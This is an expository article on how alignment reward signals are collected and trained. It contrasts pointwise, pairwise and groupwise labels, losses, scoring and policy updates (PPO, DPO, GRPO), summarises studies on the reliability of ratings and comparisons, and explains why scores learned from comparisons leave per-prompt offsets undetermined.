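# Pointwise, Pairwise and Groupwise Rewards in Language Model Alignment

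## What are the two choices in collecting rewards?

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text. Alignment is later training that steers their outputs towards what people want, such as accurate and safe answers. Most alignment methods use a reward, a number that is high for a good output and low for a bad one. Training then makes outputs with high rewards more likely.

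Developers make two choices when collecting rewards. First, they can compute the reward for one input at a time or across several different inputs, such as ten similar documents that the model has to summarise. Second, they can compute or learn the reward from a single output, a pair of outputs or a larger group. Pointwise means one, pairwise means two and groupwise means three or more. Writers use these words for both choices, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

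### From outputs to an updated policy

The process starts with an input x, usually a prompt, for which the model produces several outputs. In reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, the model being trained is called the *policy*. The policy gives every possible output y a probability, so running it four times on the same question will usually produce four different answers.

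Somebody then has to judge those answers. Xiao and Zhu's textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to do this: rating each answer (say, from one to five stars), picking the better of two answers, or putting a whole list of answers in order. These judgments are the *labels*, and a language model can supply them instead of a person.

Policy training needs rewards for many more outputs than people can label, so developers train a *reward model* to predict the labels people would have given. Xiao and Zhu describe building one from a pretrained language model. The developer joins the prompt x and the output y into one sequence and runs the model over it. The vector at the last position represents the whole sequence. Multiplying it by a learned set of weights gives a single number, r(x, y), which is the reward.

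A *judge*, which does a similar job, is a language model that developers prompt or train to assess outputs in words, scores or choices. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "discriminative" reward models, which return only a number, from "generative" ones, which write a critique that yields the number. In mathematics and programming, developers often need neither a reward model nor a judge, because a short program can compare an answer with the known solution, or run tests on the code, and return pass or fail.

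The last step changes the policy. A raw reward is a poor guide to how far an update should raise or lower an output's probability, since a score of 2.0 may be excellent on a hard prompt and mediocre on an easy one. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the *advantage*, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes the expected reward from another trained network, the value model, and limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no value model. It samples n outputs for the same prompt, obtains their rewards r₁ to rₙ, and measures each reward against the group:

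Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of output i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread. An output with an above-average reward gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely, while one with a below-average reward becomes less likely.

### Where the words come from

The terms "pointwise" and "pairwise" come from learning to rank, the field that trains models to order documents by their relevance to a search query. Liu (2009), in *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval*, sorted the field's algorithms into three approaches. A pointwise algorithm predicts the degree of relevance of one document at a time, for example by regression. A pairwise algorithm predicts which of two documents is more relevant to the same query. A listwise algorithm takes all the documents for the query together. Cao, Qin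 and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, had argued for the listwise approach on the grounds that pairwise methods ignore the fact that a ranking is a prediction about a list. Alignment researchers often use "groupwise" for much the same idea.

Liu pointed out that the form of the judgments does not determine the approach. If assessors grade documents from Bad to Perfect, a developer can turn any two documents with different grades into a pair with a winner, and can split a complete ordering into pairs just as easily. But there is no straightforward way to turn pairwise preferences into a degree of relevance for a single document.

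He also noted that in all three approaches, the scoring function used after training is usually pointwise. Whatever loss it was trained with (the loss is the measure of error that training reduces), the function takes one document and returns one number, and the search engine sorts the documents by those numbers.

*Learning Groupwise Multivariate Scoring Functions Using Deep Neural Networks* (Ai, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduces an exception to the usual univariate scoring function. It defines a scoring function as univariate if a document's score stays the same when every other document in the list is replaced. Its groupwise function takes m documents at once and returns m scores, so each score can depend on the other documents in the group. For a list longer than m, it scores many groups and averages each document's scores.

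The motivating example is a search for a musician's name. If most of the results are recent, the user may well want news or tour dates. If most are old, the user more likely wants a biography or a discography. No single document shows how old the other results are. The groupwise function significantly improved ranking on click logs from a large commercial email search engine and on a public benchmark, so the distinction mattered in practice for search before anyone applied it to language models. The distinction also let researchers vary the loss and the scoring function independently. For example, a pairwise loss could train a function that scored one document at a time or one that scored several together.

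### The two axes of Ai, Dou and Zhang

Ai, Dou and Zhang (2025) applied this vocabulary to alignment in *Improving GenIR Systems Based on User Feedback*, a chapter on generative information retrieval, meaning search systems that write their answers. The chapter classifies ways of collecting rewards along two axes.

The first choice is whether to compute rewards for each input independently (pointwise) or from two or more different inputs together (groupwise). The second is whether to compute the reward, or train the reward function, on each output independently (pointwise) or on two or more outputs together (pairwise or groupwise).

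Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is pointwise on the input axis, because human annotators judge candidate outputs for a single prompt. It can be pointwise, pairwise or groupwise on the computation or training axis, because annotators may rate outputs separately, compare them or rank them. Ai, Dou and Zhang call separate ratings uncommon in recent work.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the same framework but replaces the annotators with a language model that follows written guidelines. It is also pointwise on the input axis, and in principle it allows the same choices on the output axis. The chapter reports no known RLAIF study that used groups of outputs, and suggests that ranking many candidates directly may still have been too difficult for the language models of the time. Later work has provided groupwise AI feedback.

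Reinforcement learning from contrastive feedback (RLCF) shows why the input axis is useful. A language model that summarises similar documents one by one tends to write nearly the same summary for each. That may be harmless if a reader wants one summary, but it is a serious fault in a list of search results, where the summaries should help the reader tell the documents apart. A reward that depends on one document at a time doesn't measure what makes that document distinctive, so RLCF compares outputs across similar inputs.

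The chapter borrows the term "groupwise" a little loosely from search. In the scoring functions of Ai, Wang and colleagues, it refers to several documents for one query. If a prompt corresponds to a query and an output to a document, the equivalent in alignment is a judge that receives several outputs for one prompt. In the chapter, groupwise input instead means that several prompts or source documents enter the reward.

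The computation or training axis covers too much. In the text, the chapter classifies RLCF as groupwise on both axes, but its summary table lists RLCF's computation as pointwise. The table also lists the 2022 RLHF work of Bai and colleagues as both pointwise and pairwise. Ai, Dou and Zhang describe PPO's reward model as "essentially a pointwise output method" just after saying that RLHF usually learns from comparisons or rankings. These placements are hard to reconcile as long as "computed or trained" is a single category, but they make sense once one identifies which part of the system each refers to.

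### Four places where the choice arises

At least four parts of an alignment system can treat outputs pointwise, pairwise or groupwise. The table gives a common example of each. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in the last row, trains the policy directly on preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model.

| Part of the system | Pointwise | Pairwise | Groupwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
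| Collecting labels | A rating for each output | A choice between two outputs | A ranking of three or more outputs |
| Training the reward model | Error against a rating or a pass/fail label | Loss on the difference between two rewards | Loss on the probability of a whole ranking |
| Scoring outputs | The model or judge receives one output | It receives two outputs | It receives several outputs |
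| Updating the policy | PPO: the reward against the value model's expectation | DPO: a preferred output against a rejected one | GRPO: the reward against the group's mean |

The way a developer collects labels limits the choice of loss but doesn't determine it, for the reasons Liu gave about relevance judgments. Star ratings can train a reward model directly, or the developer can convert them into pairs and discard the ties. The developer can also train on a ranking as a whole or split it into pairs.

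The losses constrain rewards in different ways. If annotators gave output y the rating φ(x, y), the pointwise loss is typically the squared error (φ(x, y) − r(x, y))², which pulls the reward towards that rating. The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, so it is small whenever the preferred output's reward is far enough above the other's. For rankings, Xiao and Zhu present the Plackett–Luce model, which assigns a probability to the entire order. They also present a "listwise" loss that averages the pairwise loss over all pairs in the list, so a loss called listwise may contain no term that involves more than two outputs.

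In all of these losses, the reward is a function r(x, y) that takes one prompt and one output. Training on pairs means running that function twice and comparing the results, so each output is still scored separately. Scoring both outputs together would need a different design, such as a judge whose prompt contains both texts.

The standard reward model combines groupwise, pairwise and pointwise methods. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions. The labeling was groupwise, with labelers ranking four to nine outputs for each prompt. The loss was pairwise and used the pairs in each ranking, from six pairs for four outputs to 36 for nine. The finished reward model was pointwise. It took in one prompt and one response and returned one number, which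 PPO then used to update the policy.

Xiao and Zhu count the combination as a strength. Comparisons make the reward model sensitive to small differences between outputs, and since the finished model always has the same form, a developer can swap one ranking loss for another without changing the rest of the system. Ai, Dou and Zhang think that turning comparisons or rankings into separate scores usually loses a good deal of information and adds variance to the optimisation. They cite work on evaluating language models by peer review, which doesn't directly test reward models, so the size of the loss is best treated as an open question.

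### One prompt, four outputs

For example, a policy might produce outputs A, B, C and D for the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", and an annotator might rank them B, A, D, C, from best to worst. The ranking is one label for all four outputs, so the collection is groupwise.

The developer splits the ranking into its six pairs: B over A, B over D, B over C, A over D, A over C and D over C. Training with a pairwise loss adjusts the reward model so that the winner of each pair tends to get the higher reward.

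The developer then runs the trained reward model on each output separately, so the scoring is pointwise. The model gives B a reward of 2.0, A 1.4, D 1.2 and C 0.6. This example reuses the same four outputs. In real training the policy would be generating new ones, but the arithmetic would be the same.

GRPO then compares the rewards with each other. Their mean is 1.3 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1.4 for B, 0.2 for A, −0.2 for D and −1.4 for C. This makes the update groupwise. For example, output D has a positive reward, but its probability goes down because the other outputs had slightly higher rewards on average.

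The test that Ai, Wang and colleagues used for scoring functions works here too. If we replace C with a much better output whose reward is 2.6 and leave B unchanged, B's reward stays at 2.0, because C is not part of the reward model's input when it scores B. B's advantage falls from 1.4 to about 0.37, because the group's mean has risen to 1.8. In the basic form of PPO, B's advantage would also stay the same, because the value model's estimate for the prompt does not depend on the other outputs in the batch.

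The input axis stays pointwise in all these cases because there is only one prompt. A developer could change that by basing B's reward partly on how well B would answer a different prompt.

Replacing the annotator with a language model judge need not change how outputs are scored. If the judge compares outputs two at a time and the developer trains a reward model on its choices, the AI feedback is pairwise, but the reward model still scores B without seeing the other outputs. If the judge instead receives all four outputs in one prompt and supplies the reward itself, replacing C could change B's reward as well as its advantage. The same could happen if B's reward were its number of wins in a tournament against the other three.

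## How reliable are ratings, comparisons and rankings as labels?

The reward model in the last example learned from one annotator's ranking of four outputs. If the developer had instead asked the annotator to rate each output with stars, or to choose between two outputs at a time, the labels might well have disagreed with the ranking.

An annotator who rates outputs from 1 to 7 has to decide what a 5 means and apply that standard consistently to hundreds of outputs. Comparing two outputs for the same input requires no fixed standard. Ranking several outputs doesn't either, but the annotator has to keep more texts in mind.

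Ratings, comparisons and rankings can carry different amounts of information. A rating on a seven-point scale carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits. A comparison without ties carries at most one bit. Four outputs have 24 possible orders, so a ranking of them carries up to 4.6 bits, and a ranking of nine carries up to 18.5. Real labels fall short of these limits. For example, if an annotator gives every output a 5 or a 6, each rating carries at most one bit.

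Of the three labels, only a rating shows whether an output is good, since a comparison or ranking puts one output first even when all of them are terrible. Comparisons and rankings also don't record how much better one output is than another, so a slight improvement to a joke counts as much as a corrected drug dose.

### Different raters, different scales

Suppose rater 1 would give output A 7 and output B 8, while rater 2 would give them 4 and 5. Both prefer B, so either would choose it in a direct comparison. But if rater 1 scores only A and rater 2 scores only B, A gets 7 and B gets 5, and a reward model trained on those ratings learns to score A higher.

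If the raters swap outputs, B gets 8 and A gets 4, which is the right order. So if the developer assigns outputs to raters at random, the output with the higher rating is the better one only half the time.

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) analysed this situation in general. It let each rater's scale be any strictly increasing function of true quality, and assigned two items to two raters at random. It proved that no deterministic rule for picking the better item beats guessing for every possible pair of scales. A randomised rule does, by picking the higher-rated item with probability (1 + w(g))/2, where g is the gap between the two ratings and w is an increasing function that stays below 1, such as g/(1 + g).

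In the example, the misleading assignment has a gap of 2, so the rule picks B, the better output, with probability 1/6. The other assignment has a gap of 4, so the rule picks B with probability 9/10. Averaged over the two assignments, the rule is right about 53% of the time. It beats guessing because the gap is wider when the more generous rater gets the better output. So ratings from different people contain some information about which output is better, even when nothing is known about their scales, but here they are much less informative than one comparison.

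Developers usually try to remove the scale differences instead. They can subtract each rater's average and divide by that rater's standard deviation. This would fix the example, because rater 1 is simply three points more generous, but it needs many ratings from each person and fails if the scales differ in more complicated ways. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, who tried normalising reviewers' scores as programme chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012 and found that it generally did harm. Having the same person rate both outputs is more reliable, although people's standards can also drift over time.

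### Noise and time at equal effort

Even a single rater's scores are noisy. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly assigned each worker to give either scores or comparisons. They then converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items the same worker had scored higher. Because each converted comparison used only one worker's scores, differences in how strictly workers score can't explain the errors below.

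| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, converted ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
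| Quality of product tag-lines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answer, so their "error" is the share of answers that disagreed with each other. Comparisons had the lower error in six of the seven tasks and took workers 44% to 73% as long as ratings, so people apparently don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting.

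The tag-line task is the closest to judging a language model's writing, and ratings did slightly better than comparisons on it. Both kinds of label did badly, given that random answers would disagree about 50% of the time. The time savings may not carry over to language models either, because comparing two long answers means reading both, while two circles can be compared at a glance.

Shah and colleagues also worked out when each kind of label gives better estimates of quality from the same number of judgments. Suppose annotators make n judgments, spread evenly over d outputs. Let u be the standard deviation of the noise in a rating and v that of the noise in a comparison. Each output gets n/d ratings, and averaging them leaves an expected squared error of u²d/n per output. For comparisons, they use the Thurstone model, which is similar to the Bradley–Terry model but assumes normally distributed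 noise. The worst-case error of the best estimator lies between b₁v²d/n and b₂v²d/n, where b₁ and b₂ depend on v and on how widely the outputs' qualities can vary.

The factor d/n appears in every expression, so it cancels. Comparisons give the better estimate if b₂v² is less than u², and ratings do if b₁v² is greater than u². If neither condition holds, the result doesn't settle which is better. Ratings don't always win, even though each one is a number and a comparison is a single bit. With enough judgments, the answer depends only on how noisy each judgment is and how far apart the outputs are, so a developer who measures the noise in a pilot study doesn't need to revisit the choice when the dataset grows.

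That result assumes a fixed number of judgments. If a comparison takes half as long as a rating, annotators can make twice as many comparisons in the same time, which halves the error of the comparisons. The theorem also assumes that errors in ratings are independent and average out to zero, so it leaves out generous and strict raters, whose biases would further strengthen the case for comparisons.

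The error also depends on which pairs annotators compare. With d outputs, the worst-case error per output grows with d if they compare every pair, but at least with d² if they compare each output only with its neighbours in a chain. Comparing every output with one common reference gives the same worst-case error as comparing every pair, up to a constant factor, and needs far fewer distinct pairs.

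In three of the tasks, the researchers estimated the true values from the answers of five workers at a time. Using comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances between cities, from 0.33 to 0.17, and reduced it for piano notes from 0.51 to 0.44. The errors were about the same for spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of label had been almost equally noisy. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

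### The same outputs, labelled both ways

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons of a language model's outputs lead to the same preferences. The models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but few studies have collected both ratings and comparisons of the same outputs on this scale.

Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, wrote five outputs for each of about 5,200 prompts. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then rated 24,600 outputs from 1 to 7 and compared 46,500 pairs. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, and the pair counted as a tie if the two choices differed. On Mechanical Turk, thirteen people rated the outputs in 500 of these pairs and thirteen others compared them, with four people labelling each item.

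The researchers converted the ratings into preferences, so a response rated 5 was preferred to one rated 4, and two responses rated 5 were tied. They then checked these preferences against the direct comparisons.

| Result | Humans (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same verdict both ways | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie one way, a winner the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
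| Ties in the converted ratings | 40.8% | 57.4% |
| Ties in the direct comparisons | 30.9% | 47.1% |

The two methods disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for humans and 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of these disagreements involved a tie. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a large share of the outputs a 5 or a 6, which is why 57.4% of its pairs became ties after conversion. The standard pairwise loss can't use ties, so a developer who converted those ratings would have to discard more than half the pairs.

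Even without the ties, the labels don't look very reliable. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one in about 66% of cases for humans and 62% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 50% expected by chance.

We can't easily tell how much of the human disagreement comes from the type of label, because different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, and people often disagree even on the same task. One annotator's comparison matched the majority verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. With the same half credit, the ratings and comparisons in the table above match 63.1% of the time. The second figure isn't quite equivalent, because it uses verdicts pooled from several people, which should be steadier than one person's. Still, much of the apparent conflict between ratings and comparisons could be ordinary disagreement between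 annotators.

The result for GPT-3.5-Turbo is easier to interpret because the same model gave both kinds of label. Changing the randomness setting barely affected how often its labels disagreed. In a smaller test, GPT-4's labels disagreed on 50% of pairs.

The methods disagreed partly because many pairs were close. When both methods picked a winner, the average gap between the two outputs' ratings was larger if the methods agreed. Annotators also seem to have weighed qualities differently. In one case, those who compared two outputs preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the task. Bansal and colleagues also asked annotators to rate each of two outputs shown together. The preferences from these ratings differed from those from separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, so seeing a second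 output may change an annotator's judgment even when the task is still to rate each output.

The choice between ratings and comparisons also affected evaluation. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For 553 new prompts, each reward model picked the best of 64 outputs from Alpaca-7B, and evaluators judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people compared the answers directly, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers separately, the reward model trained on ratings did better, raising the win rate by 5 points, while the one trained on comparisons raised it by 4.3. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the evaluator.

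A win rate over 553 prompts has a standard error of about two points, so the reversal's gap of 0.7 points is no evidence that the reward model trained on ratings was better. However, a lead of six points under one evaluation method did disappear under the other. Ties may be part of the reason. Each tie counted as half a win, which pulls win rates towards 50%, and ratings had produced more ties than comparisons did in the earlier labels.

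### Agreement, time and cost in 2025

Mechanical Turk workers are not specialists, so some of this noise might come from the annotators. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) used professional translators instead, and had the same three people judge each translation in all three conditions. In the first condition, they marked the errors in one translation at a time, and a formula turned the marks into a score. In the second, they marked the errors in two translations shown side by side. In the third, they only compared the two translations, on a five-point scale from one being much better to the other being much better.

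Agreement was low with all three methods. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, marking one translation at a time gave 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German. Choosing the better translation gave only slightly higher agreement, 0.24 for both. Marking errors side by side gave 0.25 for Chinese to English and 0.36 for English to German.

Seeing a second translation may help because translators then mark errors more consistently. When two translations shared an error, translators who saw them separately often marked it in one and missed it in the other. For Chinese to English, they marked shared errors consistently about 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% when they saw them side by side. Some of the gain could come from experience, because the separate marks date from 2023 and the side-by-side marks from 2024.

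Ties made up about 7% of pairs when translators worked on one translation at a time and 16% to 19% when they simply chose the better one, the opposite of the pattern Bansal and colleagues found. An error score can take many values, so two scores rarely match, whereas two ratings on a seven-point scale often do. A low tie rate therefore doesn't show that labels are reliable, and Song and colleagues think that separate marking sometimes created differences between equally good translations.

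They estimate that choosing the better translation costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. But marking errors is slower than giving a quick rating, so we can't conclude that comparisons are cheaper than ratings.

Asking annotators for the size of a preference adds fairly little work. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) had five people state, for more than 25,000 pairs of outputs, how much they would pay to get the better output instead of the worse one. The annotators reported anecdotally that this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on the choices. The amounts therefore weren't just noise, but the first model had the advantage of being trained on the quantity it was tested on. The payments were hypothetical. People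 also differ in how freely they name sums of money, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts.

Replacing human annotators with a language model changes the cost far more than changing the type of label does. Bansal and colleagues paid about 17 cents per human label in 2023, but 0.6 cents per GPT-3.5-Turbo rating and 1.3 cents per comparison, including a second run with the two responses swapped. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that marking errors in 1,000 generated texts costs about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. On that task, o3-mini's agreement with human annotators mostly matched their agreement with each other, but language models fell well short of human agreement when marking propaganda techniques.

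### Ranking to save reading time

The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of outputs. Bansal and colleagues had five outputs per prompt, so they needed five ratings or ten comparisons for each prompt. They spent $150 on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 on its comparisons.

OpenAI's InstructGPT team collected comparisons faster by asking annotators to rank several outputs at once. With four outputs, annotators would have to read twelve texts to make six separate comparisons, but only four to make a ranking. With nine outputs, the 36 pairs would require 72 readings instead of nine. The real saving is smaller, since someone ranking nine outputs will reread several of them.

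The pairs from a ranking are also less useful than the same number of separate comparisons. If a labeler misreads one of nine answers and puts it at the wrong end of the list, up to eight of the 36 pairs will be wrong for the same reason. Separate comparisons by different people would make such errors more independent and could show when people disagree about a pair, which a single ranking can't do.

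Long lists are also hard to judge. Shah and colleagues cite a recommendation from psychology to compare no more than seven options at a time, fewer than InstructGPT's maximum of nine. They extended their theory to annotators picking the best of m items and found that, for small m, changing m changes the error only by a constant factor. The theory doesn't determine the best m, because the noise in each choice also grows with the length of the list.

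Machine translation researchers have changed how they collect human judgements more than once. Song and colleagues recount that the field's main annual evaluation moved from five-point ratings to rankings of five translations in 2007, because annotators agreed with each other more when ranking. In the same year, other researchers argued for comparing two translations at a time, which they considered more intuitive. By 2016 the evaluation had gone back to ratings, now from 0 to 100, which were reliable when each translation received at least 15. As the systems improved, annotators began to rate excellent human translations below machine ones, and in 2021 the organisers began asking experts to mark errors.

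## What does a reward learned from comparisons leave undetermined?

The developer chooses a loss to turn annotators' ratings or comparisons into a reward. A loss on comparisons only determines how far apart two scores should be, whereas a loss on ratings ties each score to the annotators' scale.

### Three losses

For ratings, the usual loss is the squared error, (r(x, y) − φ(x, y))², where r(x, y) is the model's score and φ(x, y) is the annotator's rating. If the rating is 4 and the score is 3.5, the loss is 0.25.

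Some annotators only mark outputs as good or bad. Let z be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. The loss first turns the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when t is 0. The cross-entropy loss is then:

L = −z log σ(r(x, y)) − (1 − z) log(1 − σ(r(x, y)))

The logarithms are natural, and one of the two terms is always zero. A score of 2 means the model gives the output an 88% chance of being marked good.

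For pairs, let y₁ be the preferred output and y₂ the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model says that an annotator prefers y₁ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the difference is 1, the predicted preference is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. Adding 100 to both scores leaves all three numbers unchanged. But if the annotator had rated the outputs 2 and 1, the same change would raise the squared error on each from 0 to 10,000. With a model trained on good/bad labels, it would raise the predicted probability that each output is good to almost 1.

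### An offset for every input

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding one constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. In practice the constant can also differ between prompts, because both outputs in a comparison normally answer the same prompt. Let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt. Then:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

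The offset c(x) cancels in every pair of outputs to the same prompt x. We could add 100 to all the scores for a question about the sky and subtract 50 from all the scores for a question about tax without changing the loss over the whole dataset. With 10,000 prompts, the loss leaves 10,000 such offsets undetermined, unless annotators also compare outputs to different prompts. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

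An answer about the sky that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than an answer about tax that scores 1. The scores may be uncalibrated, meaning that the same score can stand for different quality on different inputs.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show why squared error doesn't have this problem. Suppose a prompt has n rated outputs, eᵢ is the score of output i minus its rating, and ē is the average of these errors. The average squared error splits into two parts:

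(1/n) Σ eᵢ² = (1/n) Σ (eᵢ − ē)² + ē²

Squared error on ratings has two parts. The first measures errors in the differences between the scores of outputs for the same prompt. The second measures whether the scores for that prompt are too high or too low overall, and adding the same constant to all of those scores changes only this part. Minimising squared error therefore moves the average score for each prompt towards the average rating. The Bradley–Terry loss has no equivalent of the second part.

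### Where the offset matters

The offset doesn't matter when a developer chooses the best of several outputs to one prompt, because it shifts every score equally. For the same reason, it doesn't affect GRPO's advantages. If we add 100 to every reward in the earlier example with four outputs, the group's mean also rises by 100 and the standard deviation stays the same, so B's advantage is still 1.4. PPO subtracts the value model's estimate instead of the group's mean, so it removes the offset only to the extent that the value model has learned it.

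A fixed quality threshold is riskier. Suppose a developer discards every output that scores below 1. If the offset is +2 for the sky question and −2 for the tax question, mediocre answers about the sky will pass and good answers about tax will fail. A single score also isn't the probability that an answer is correct, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls for a further calibration step before a developer uses scores to block unsafe outputs or send difficult prompts to another model.

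Reward thresholds seem to transfer poorly between datasets. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the outputs for half the prompts in HelpSteer, a dataset of rated outputs. The thresholds kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but five of the six kept 46% to 60% on a newer dataset, HelpSteer2. Part of that increase may reflect better outputs, since different models wrote the outputs in the two datasets.

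Scores learned from comparisons can't show when every output is bad, because the comparisons themselves can't. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) found that on a film-review task, the number of times the chosen output failed a minimum standard more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. They point out that HelpSteer2's preference data includes a label for cases where neither output is valid, but its creators removed those cases before training. Rho and Lee instead let annotators reject all the outputs, which gives a score of zero a meaning.

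### Choosing training data across inputs

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, by scoring outputs to thousands of prompts and keeping those that score highest overall. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much the choice of loss affects this filtering. They trained reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on the same 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2, some with the Bradley–Terry loss on the preferences and others with squared error on the ratings. Each model then scored 1,512 outputs to 378 HelpSteer prompts, and the researchers kept the top 30%. Human annotators had rated the outputs for helpfulness from 0 to 4.

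With the larger models, the outputs chosen by the Bradley–Terry model had an average rating of 3.04, compared with 3.22 for the model trained on ratings and 2.83 for a random choice. When the task was only to pick the best of four outputs to each prompt, the gap between the two models shrank from 0.18 points to 0.016, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The missing offset explains only part of the gap. The researchers also trained a model with squared error on the difference between the two ratings in each pair, which leaves the offset undetermined too. Its selection averaged 3.16, so removing the information about each prompt's average lowered the result by 0.06 points. The remaining 0.12 probably comes from other differences between the methods, such as the information lost when two ratings become one choice.

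A second experiment used four outputs for each of 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. Removing the part of the loss that fits each prompt's average slightly improved the larger model's accuracy on pairs, from 75.3% to 76.1%, but lowered the average rating of the outputs it selected by 0.12 points. Common benchmarks for reward models measure only accuracy on pairs, so they would have given a higher score to the model that was worse at filtering data.

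It isn't clear that better filtering leads to a better policy. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one policy on data filtered with the prompt offsets and another on data filtered without them. Evaluations by language model judges favored neither policy. But neither was noticeably better than the model it started from, so the test couldn't show much.

### How comparable are real scores?

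The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine the offset for each prompt, but a trained reward model still has one, and it needn't be random because the model uses the same weights for all prompts. Suppose the model learns from many comparisons that factual errors make an output lose. If every output for a new prompt contains errors, the model will probably give them all low scores.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the offsets carry useful information by removing them from the scores of six released reward models. They generated twelve extra outputs for each HelpSteer prompt and subtracted their average score from each candidate's score. This preserved the ranking within every prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected outputs by 0.07 to 0.33 points, with the largest drop in a model trained on pairs. So the raw scores contained information about which prompts had better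 outputs, and subtracting each prompt's average before filtering data may make the selection worse.

That doesn't mean the scores were well calibrated. On HelpSteer2, 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores was between prompts, while the human ratings barely varied between prompts. The figures for the three models trained on ratings rather than pairs were 34%, 51% and 57%, so training on ratings doesn't guarantee scores that are comparable across prompts.

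In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured calibration across inputs more directly. They trained a reward model on 186,000 real conversations, using users' follow-up messages to sort each response into one of four levels of satisfaction. They then took 948 other responses, each to a different query, and calculated how often a response that pleased its user scored higher than one that didn't. Their model did significantly better than models trained on preference pairs, but it had an advantage because the same automatic method had labelled the training and test conversations. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the model to select HelpSteer outputs, the selected outputs averaged 3.24, while those selected by six other models averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

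"Calibration" can also mean that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a calibrated model is right on 73% of the pairs where it is 73% confident. Peng and colleagues report an average mismatch of 2.8 percentage points for their model and 8.8 for ArmoRM, an older reward model. Both figures come from comparing outputs to the same prompt, so changing a prompt's offset wouldn't affect them. A low mismatch is therefore no evidence that scores are comparable across prompts.

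### Ratings can drift too

Training with squared error fixes the offset by fitting it to the ratings. If generous annotators rate some prompts and strict annotators rate others, the model learns to score responses to the first set of prompts higher, even if the responses are equally good.

The scale can also change with the input. Rho and Lee suggest that people demand more of a factual answer than of creative writing, where they tolerate small errors. A 4 for a poem and a 4 for an answer about a drug dose may therefore mean different things, even if the same person gave both.

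The two HelpSteer datasets show how uncertain the scale is. About a quarter of the variation in ratings was between prompts in HelpSteer, but almost none was in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer's annotators rated each output independently, while HelpSteer2's rated them sequentially, which may have encouraged them to compare outputs to the same prompt. But the annotators and the models that wrote the outputs also differed, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

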